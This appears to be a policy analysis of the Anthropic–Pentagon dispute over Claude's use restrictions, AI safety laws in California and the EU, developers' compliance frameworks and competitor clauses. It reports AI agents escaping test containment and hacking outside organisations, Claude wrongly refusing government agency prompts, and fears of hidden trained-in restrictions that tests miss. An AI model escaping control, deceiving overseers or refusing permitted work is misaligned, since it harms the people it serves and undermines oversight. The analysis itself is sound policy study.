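Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The two limits were therefore promises in a contract, and Anthropic would not have been able to see if the Pentagon had broken them.

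The government offered no evidence against this account, and its argument changed. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the final briefs, government lawyers said that access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" new version.

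The later argument is better because Anthropic decides how to train a model before anyone at the Pentagon sees it, and training can make a model refuse certain tasks. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. In the order, Lin found no sign that anyone had acted maliciously or carelessly. But the agency learned of the restrictions only when Claude refused its prompts, and finding out that way would be much worse in combat.

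Testing reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it. If the Pentagon tries 3,000 prompts drawn at random from its normal work and Claude refuses none of them, the Pentagon can be 95% confident that the refusal rate on such prompts is below about 0.1% (3 ÷ 3,000). But it has learned almost nothing about refusals that depend on a condition missing from the tests. This limit applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" system.

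The right to reject an update also has a drawback, because the Pentagon would still depend on Anthropic for improvements. If it distrusted every new version, it could keep the old one, but it would gradually fall behind users who had updated.

### What the judges decided

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and in August ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and gone beyond what the law behind the designation allows. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, and openly refusing to accept a contract term is not covert.

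She took the government's silence on Anthropic's access as a concession that the fear of interference during an operation was "entirely unfounded". On updates, she noted that the Pentagon controlled when any future model went into use and had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a vulnerability. She also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. In April the White House had discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos.

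The second designation relied on a different law, so Anthropic had to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was still unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao and Katsas upheld the designation on 25 September, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.

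Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain* (2026) explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person", even without hostile intent. The majority concluded that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. He had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the legal test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

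| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | Appeals court majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic need access to the deployed model? | It had none, so the original fear was unfounded | No, a risk could exist without it |
| Was control over training enough? | No, without some reason to expect sabotage | Yes, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude |
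| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did skipping required procedures matter? | Yes, the outcome might have been different | No, the error was harmless |

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But its reading of the broader law is hard to limit, because developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes Anthropic's argument that the ruling would presumptively cover every government contractor. That claim may be too broad for contractors in general, but an AI developer has good reason to worry about the ruling.

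Anthropic filed that request on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, though Morse thought the full court would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures, but the Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Mondaq advises contractors that they have to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

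### What rivals and other agencies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none had raised Anthropic's concerns. His January instruction applied to all suppliers, so any developer that has signed a new contract since then has presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form. That phrase does not specify who decides whether a use is lawful, or whether a developer may keep its own technical limits.

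OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon just as Anthropic's talks collapsed. Lin's order mentions the agreement only through an internal memo by Amodei, which a news site published. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge because he wrote the memo on the day the government cut off his company. The order does not describe how the layer worked. If the layer included filters that OpenAI could update, OpenAI would have had more control over a deployed model than Anthropic did, and the Pentagon's objection to vendor control would look selective.

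The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed in a personal capacity.

Other parts of the government continued to buy Claude. On 27 October the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, expanded an existing agreement with Anthropic. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* reports that federal, state and local bodies pay by usage at a 40% discount, whereas the earlier offer cost $1 per user. Anthropic says about 500 government organisations use its models.

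The agreement does not lift the Pentagon's exclusion, and it is in tension with the June 2026 directive against AI suppliers that restrict government use. The terms that MeriTalk reports concern price and security, so they do not show whether civilian agencies accepted Anthropic's two limits. Those limits would rarely matter to an agency that wants help with paperwork or software. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of a compromise on permitted use, but it suggests that much of the government does not fear sabotage.

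### Which terms could have prevented the dispute

By 9 January each side knew what the other wanted, so clearer terms on permitted use would have resolved little misunderstanding. Clearer terms could have exposed the disagreement sooner, though. If the Pentagon had asked for "all lawful uses" before signing the July 2025 agreement, either side could have declined the deal before the military came to depend more heavily on Claude. A clause fixing the permitted uses for the full two years would have given both sides some stability, but they would have had the same argument at renewal.

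Michael's "very close" email is some evidence against this view, because it suggests there was wording both sides could have accepted. But by then Anthropic was negotiating under the threat of exclusion, and a supplier in that position might accept terms it would otherwise refuse.

Part of the argument about use was about procedure. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He based his claim that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations on this account. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy. Still, no commander would want to telephone a supplier during an attack. The contract could have listed emergency exceptions in advance and let the Pentagon invoke one immediately and report it afterwards. Anthropic would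 have had to trust those reports, as it already had to trust the Pentagon to follow the policy.

Uncertainty about updates was easier to reduce. A contract could have included four terms:

- Anthropic has no access to a model after delivery, and the Pentagon may inspect the system to confirm this.
- The Pentagon approves every new version and may keep using an approved one for a fixed period, even if the contract ends early.
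- Anthropic discloses any restriction it has deliberately trained into a version and gives notice before adding another.
- Each new version must pass an agreed set of military tasks before it replaces the old one.

According to Ramasamy, much of the first two terms was already normal practice, but Michael's memo shows that he either did not know this or did not believe it. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the Pentagon had raised it before acting. The third term addresses the appeals court's concern about restrictions built in through training. It would make hiding such a restriction a breach of contract, though it cannot prove that a model has no hidden restrictions. The fourth term would give the two sides a shared definition of a working update.

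These terms probably would not have prevented the exclusion. According to Lin's order, nothing in the record shows that the Pentagon worried about supply-chain risk until the dispute over permitted use became public. Control of updates seems to have been a justification for the exclusion more than a cause of it. But the possibility of restrictions in future models was central to the government's victory in the appeals court. Better terms on updates would have weakened the government's case there and let the two sides argue about autonomous weapons and surveillance without also arguing about sabotage.

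### The best case for each side

The Pentagon's main principle is that officials who answer to voters should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology can be an operational risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage. That risk grows as the military becomes more dependent on the technology. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran a month after the ban. An official planning for the next war could sensibly prefer a supplier that shares the Pentagon's view of what the model is for, since that supplier will train every future version.

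Anthropic argues that a supplier may say what its product cannot safely do, and that a customer who disagrees can buy a different one. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin wrote in March that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". Hegseth instead tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the military, but the government later conceded that his order had no legal basis. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

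The Pentagon's argument justifies choosing a different supplier, which Anthropic never contested, but not punishing Anthropic's unrelated business. It is harder to say whether the Pentagon may also keep Claude out of its contractors' work. It has a reasonable interest in doing so, because a restriction in a contractor's software could disrupt an operation just as one in the Pentagon's own software could. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, and the record contains no explanation of why the Pentagon considered those rules inadequate.

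The dispute also gives other customers unusually good evidence that Anthropic meant to keep the two limits in its usage policy, because Amodei refused to drop them two days after Hegseth had told him what the penalty would be. Michael suspected that the company was seeking publicity, and its revenue did grow that spring, but Amodei could not have counted on a court stepping in within a month. If stating a restriction openly can lead to exclusion, other developers have a reason to leave theirs vague or unpublished, and the Pentagon would then know less about what the models it uses might refuse to do.

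## Published frameworks under California and European law

The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for insisting on a published restriction, whereas California and the European Union want published rules and legally require developers to write and follow them. Both leave most of the content to the developer, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less in the document that the law covers. OpenAI and Anthropic each now have a compliance framework as well as an older voluntary policy, and the two documents contain different commitments.

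### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

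The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, protection against theft, and risks from models used only by the company's own staff. The law does not set the thresholds or specify what must happen when a model crosses one. A developer could meet the requirements with an ambitious plan or a modest one, but it must then follow that plan.

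A developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Because that period starts when the change is made, the published framework could be out of date for up to a month. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter, since it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report gives the model's intended uses and any general restrictions, and summarises the company's risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The developer's framework must explain how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so a dispute like the one over Gemini 3 Deep Think would start from Google's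 own definition.

State officials receive some information that the public does not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. A developer must also report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

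The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury after a model escapes control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no known injuries, so OpenAI may have had to report it only if it fitted the fourth category. The California State Assembly's list of amendments to the bill includes a narrower definition of incidents and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

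Only the state attorney general can sue for that penalty, which applies to each violation and depends on its severity. Violations include breaking the framework, failing to report an incident, and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance. A developer has a defence for a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but not for breaking the framework. In a case like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a company that sincerely misread its framework could therefore have a defence for what it said about its compliance, but not for the breach itself.

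The law also protects employees who assess or manage these risks. They can report a violation to the attorney general, and a large developer must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on its investigation. These employees are probably the most likely source of evidence about a breach inside a company, because customers and outside researchers cannot look there.

### What the European Union requires

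The EU's AI Act applies directly to developers of general-purpose models. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), their basic duties are to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training material, and tell companies that build the model into their products what it can and cannot do. If a model could cause widespread harm, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These additional duties apply even to developers who release the model under an open licence.

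The Act's language is general, so independent experts drew up a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that sets out how to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show that it complies with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed.

The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models. A developer that signs the Code writes a framework, though the public may see only a summary of it. For each model, the developer also gives the EU's AI Office a confidential Model Report, in which it explains what risks it found and why it considers them acceptable. The AI Office can therefore see much more of a developer's reasoning than a customer can.

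| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Main public documents | Framework, and a transparency report for each release | Summary of the framework, and a summary of training material |
| For officials only | Summaries of risk from internal use | Model Report |
| Information for operators | Intended uses and general restrictions, in the public report | The model's capabilities and limits |
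| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Deadline depends on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforced by | State attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Office |

Under the Act, an insurer building a claims-sorting tool is entitled to learn the model's limits. The duties that Arab48 lists do not include notice before a developer retires a snapshot, so for that the insurer still depends on its contract and the developer's own notice periods. If the insurer does not get the information it is owed, it can complain through a reporting channel that the AI Office has opened for companies that build on models.

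The duties began in August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that it can also cut off a company's access to the EU market. A fine would probably take a long time to impose, because the procedural rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* let a developer see the file and answer the Commission's preliminary findings in writing.

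### How OpenAI's compliance framework changes

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after California's law took effect. The document is both the framework that California law requires from OpenAI and the public summary of the company's European framework. It covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

OpenAI sets out who can propose a change: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel, or executive leadership. The legal department oversees the process and decides which changes the company needs to make. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". The text does not require either body to approve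 them. OpenAI must then publish the change and the reasons for it in a changelog within 30 days of making it.

This improves on the Preparedness Framework, which does not require OpenAI to notify the public of changes. But OpenAI does not define "material", and nobody outside the company has a role in the decision. Readers can expect to learn of an important change within a month, but they have no way to object before it takes effect.

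OpenAI also promises to assess the whole framework at least once every 12 months. If it finds that it has not followed the European Code, it will write and carry out a plan to correct this. It makes no matching promise about California's law.

### One update under both laws

Changes to a model follow a different procedure from changes to the framework. Suppose OpenAI releases a model on 1 February and submits a Model Report to the AI Office. On 1 April, OpenAI trains the model further so that it can work longer on software tasks, and keeps its name. The model now succeeds on 55% of a set of hacking tests, up from 40%.

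OpenAI might not discover this immediately, because its framework permits but does not require "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model. If OpenAI does run one, it then has to ask whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". OpenAI's examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident.

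The answer depends on what OpenAI argued in the original Model Report. If it argued in February that the model was too weak to automate an attack, a gain of 15 percentage points is a serious problem for that argument. If it relied instead on filters that block hacking requests regardless of the model's skill, it could say its argument still held.

If OpenAI decides that the update has undermined its case, it carries out a full risk assessment and then updates the Model Report "as appropriate". Its framework gives no deadline for this, so a signatory would have to look to the Code for one. If OpenAI decides otherwise, the February report stands until the next regular check. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides once every six months whether an update is necessary, which in this example means by 1 August. It will not consider one necessary on any of these grounds:

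- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under a test in the Code.

The first exception makes sense and would not apply here if OpenAI accepted that the gain was material. The second saves OpenAI from rewriting a report on a model it is about to replace, but the older model can stay on sale for months after its replacement's release, and OpenAI's plans can change, as they did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The framework does not specify what happens to the postponed update if the new model is never released.

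California's rule could apply sooner. If the April update produced a "substantially modified" model, OpenAI would have to publish a transparency report by the day it released the update. But the examples in OpenAI's framework of when to update a report cover only models subject to the EU Act, and the framework has no separate test for what counts as a substantial modification in California. An operator therefore cannot tell from the document whether an update of this size would lead to a public report. If OpenAI decided that only the European duty applied, the AI Office might receive a revised Model Report while the insurer didn't learn of the change until its own tests showed a difference.

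### Binding and voluntary promises compared

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document applied the relevant parts of the framework to its legal obligations. Each document goes further than the other in some respects.

| | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
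| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| Manipulation | Not a main category | Included, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |
| A model at the top hacking level | OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards | No automatic halt, but no release unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
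| Internal use | Specific safeguards for large-scale use of some models | Applies "in some cases" |
| Public notice of changes | No requirement | Within 30 days of a material change |

OpenAI's compliance framework covers smaller disasters than its older policy does, and an additional kind of danger, because the laws cover them. It is weaker on what OpenAI must do when a model becomes dangerous. It describes three tiers of hacking ability but does not attach particular safeguards to each. The upper two tiers closely resemble the High and Critical levels in the older policy. The most worrying difference is that the framework is vague about internal use, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

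OpenAI also writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for how it makes release decisions. A prosecutor could argue that this brings parts of that older policy under California's law. OpenAI could answer that it has clearly identified which document is its legal framework. No court appears to have settled the question.

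Anthropic separated its binding and voluntary documents earlier. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, and said the framework would cover that law and other regulation while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Gallagher objects that the binding document is much thinner, because it defines tiers of risk without attaching any binding safeguards to them. She concludes that Anthropic treated the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments".

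Anthropic's voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, says in identical wording in versions 3.0 and 3.4 that the company wants to keep the policy focused on the most important measures for the catastrophic risks it prioritises, and will use separate documents where regulations go further or differ. This is a good reason for putting extra material in a second document. Anthropic's compliance framework covers hacking, for example, which is not among the main thresholds in its voluntary policy. But it does not explain why Anthropic left the voluntary policy's stronger safeguards out of the compliance framework, when California's law would have allowed it to include them.

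The law lets a developer change its framework at any time if it publishes the change and its reasons, so flexibility is not a convincing explanation either. A better defence, which Anthropic does not offer, is that legal liability can discourage honesty. In 2024 the company disclosed four failures to follow its policy. If that policy had been its legal framework under SB 53, each disclosure could have been evidence of a violation. A developer in that position might write looser rules or look less hard for its own mistakes.

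Gallagher's charge is largely fair as a description of the documents, though it does not prove that Anthropic was trying to avoid liability. The gap between the compliance framework and the voluntary policy was widest when the framework appeared, because the policy still included the promise to pause. Anthropic removed that promise two months later.

That sequence also shows a limit of the law. In December 2025 Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would ensure developers could not abandon their commitments "quietly". Anthropic published a long explanation when it dropped the pause, but the legal duty to justify changes did not apply, because the promise was in its voluntary policy and not in its compliance framework.

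xAI used one document for both purposes, so California's law covered its limit on dishonesty until the company removed that limit six months later.

### What regulators have done so far

At the end of July 2026, two days before the European Commission's new powers took effect, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their models' hacking incidents before disclosing the incidents publicly, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission added 38 people to the AI Office and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

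The AI Office's first formal requests for information followed in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August.

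Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training material or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. A developer that was left out may therefore have been cooperating well, so outsiders can conclude little from who received a request.

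In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* adds that the Commission found what the companies had volunteered insufficient. The questions covered the same subjects as the August safety requests, so they may have come from the same letters.

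The case could depend on whether the Act applies at all. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* offered a compromise, in which the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That is a sensible aim, because the victim of a break-in is no better off if the model was unreleased. However, a developer's duties would then begin only after its containment had failed, too late to help prevent the escape. By mid-October the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

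An official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, confirmed at the end of September that the agency was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) describes the inquiry as industry-wide. The FTC has published no findings, so it is unclear whether it is comparing the companies' conduct with their published frameworks.

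California went further when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September and soon subpoenaed OpenAI for more information. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the department was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

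On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that it did both by using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

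Neither news report mentions a claim under SB 53, although the law had been in force for more than six months when the incident occurred. One likely reason is that the older laws allow for a court order and the loss of profits, which could affect OpenAI far more than a $1 million penalty under SB 53. To win such a penalty, the state would also have to prove that OpenAI had broken a framework that OpenAI itself wrote, and that framework is vague about internal use.

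Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's assurances about safety and security were deceptive. If a court agrees, a company could be liable for misleading assurances in any document, including a voluntary policy. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to any document. A developer that keeps its strongest promises out of its compliance framework therefore gains less protection than it might expect.

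### New York, Illinois and federal pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. CSIS notes that the act gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

Illinois went further with its Senate Bill 315, which requires developers to have a third party evaluate them. Legislators in California and New York considered similar duties but removed them before their bills became law. California asks developers only to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. The Illinois rule addresses the main weakness of a self-written framework, which is that the developer also judges whether it has complied. But if the framework's promises are vague, an auditor will probably find that the developer has kept them.

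Federal policy could undo some of this. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, but President Trump signed an order in December 2025 creating a task force to challenge those laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to replace them with a light national law. CSIS had found no federal replacement as of June 2026. California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it, so operators and investors who rely on a state-mandated framework have to allow for the possibility that the legal duty behind it will end.

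### Whether legal force makes promises more credible

When Anthropic endorsed California's bill, it argued that developers should be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face financial penalties. Quek's experiments on tied hands suggested that the penalty has to be large enough to matter.

A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, roughly the rate Gallagher reports for Anthropic in early 2026, would take in $1 million, California's maximum penalty, in about 26 minutes. The maximum European fine would be $600 million, or 11 days of revenue. If the developer could earn an extra 5% of one month's revenue, about $83 million, by skipping a required test and releasing a model early, one maximum penalty in California would not deter it. The maximum European fine would deter it if it thought the chance of having to pay was more than about one in seven (83 ÷ 600).

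These figures exclude legal costs, lost customers, the possibility of several violations at once, and the Commission's power to take a model off the European market, which could cost far more than a fine. Even so, California's penalty alone is too small to make a valuable promise credible, and Europe's is large enough only if the Commission is willing to impose it.

The laws do more to make developers' information reliable than to hold developers to their promises. A developer can revise an inconvenient promise, but it cannot lawfully lie about what it has done. California's rules also create a public record of each material change and the reasons for it, which would otherwise depend on each company's own practice. Regulators can use that record to ask better questions, and rivals can learn what another developer has tested, though less about what it will do next year.

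The documents give some support to the opposite worry, that legal force makes developers promise less. Anthropic's binding framework has fewer commitments than its voluntary one, OpenAI's leaves out the halt in development, and xAI dropped its numeric limits after they became legally binding. This doesn't prove that the law caused the changes. Anthropic also weakened its voluntary policy, though SB 53's duty to comply gave it no reason to, and xAI had already broken its limit when the limit was still voluntary.

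The laws also broadened some commitments. OpenAI's compliance framework covers smaller disasters than its voluntary policy does, and the company now has to explain material changes. Overall, the laws seem to have extended some coverage to more subjects while leaving the strict if-then rules voluntary.

Gallagher summarises Dean Ball's view that the law's flexibility is a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to choose the best standards. He is probably right about detailed tests, since a benchmark written into law in 2025 would have been useless by the end of 2026. Gallagher proposes that someone other than the companies write the standards. She points to American accounting, where a federal regulator oversees an expert non-profit that sets the rules. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would choose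 the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop the technical methods. No such body exists yet for frontier models.

A legislature could fix part of the problem by requiring developers to attach at least one specific, checkable consequence to each capability threshold in their frameworks, and to announce any weakening of that consequence 30 days before it takes effect instead of up to 30 days after. Developers would still choose their own thresholds and tests, but they could no longer comply by describing levels of danger without committing to any specific action when a model reaches them.

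## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

California's law puts the same requirements on every large developer it covers, but a company that adopts a strict voluntary rule takes on a burden its rivals don't share. Several developers have tried to limit that burden with competitor clauses. Some clauses let a developer relax its rules when a rival is careless, while others require it to do more when its rivals are careful.

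### How the clauses compare

Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a kind of ability if another developer releases a system with High or Critical ability of that kind and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

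The competitor clause's conditions are fairly demanding, but they do not apply when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides, under the same framework, whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient. The group takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose, so a careless rival could influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

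In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a model's risk level could also depend on what rivals had released. A model reached the highest level if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so Meta could argue that its model did not meet this test if a rival's released model already enabled the same attack. OpenAI largely avoids this problem in its thresholds by comparing a model with the tools people had before frontier AI.

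Anthropic's clauses are in Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes three situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
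| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' protection, and delay until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

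Williams and Freund explain that this reverses Anthropic's earlier approach. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if its competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

OpenAI's and Google's clauses therefore allow a developer to match a rival's lack of restraint, while Anthropic's require it to match a rival's restraint. The two approaches could lead to much the same result if developers knew exactly what their rivals were doing, but they differ most when the evidence is poor. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has failed to do so, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has strong evidence about its rivals. Since developers usually know little about each other's safeguards, OpenAI's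 clause should hold it to its own standard more often than Anthropic's clauses do.

Anthropic's appendix also leaves out an important case, in which Anthropic and two rivals are about equally advanced and only one of the rivals can make a strong argument that its models are safe. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it would not have a lead and not all its competitors would be careful. It says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover, but that leaves the decision to its judgement. Anthropic probably left this case out deliberately, since it had this situation in mind when it dropped its general promise to pause.

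A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated research threshold. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that this threshold had been met. It is unclear which of the three situations, if any, has applied since then.

### A game with two developers

A simple game shows when a conditional promise can work. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back a risky model or release it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

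| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play once and cannot observe each other, both release. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. They end up with 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if neither had released.

Now suppose that each holds back only as long as the other does. If A secretly breaks the arrangement, then with probability *p* B finds out in time and releases too, and both get 1. Otherwise A gets the full prize of 4.

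expected payoff from breaking = 4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*

Holding back yields 3, so neither developer gains by breaking the arrangement if *p* is at least 1/3. If releasing alone yields 6, breaking the arrangement yields 6 − 5*p*, and *p* must be at least 3/5 to remove the gain. If releasing alone yields 11, *p* must be at least 4/5. An arrangement that works for today's models could therefore fail for a much more valuable one, even if both developers are as good at watching each other as they are now.

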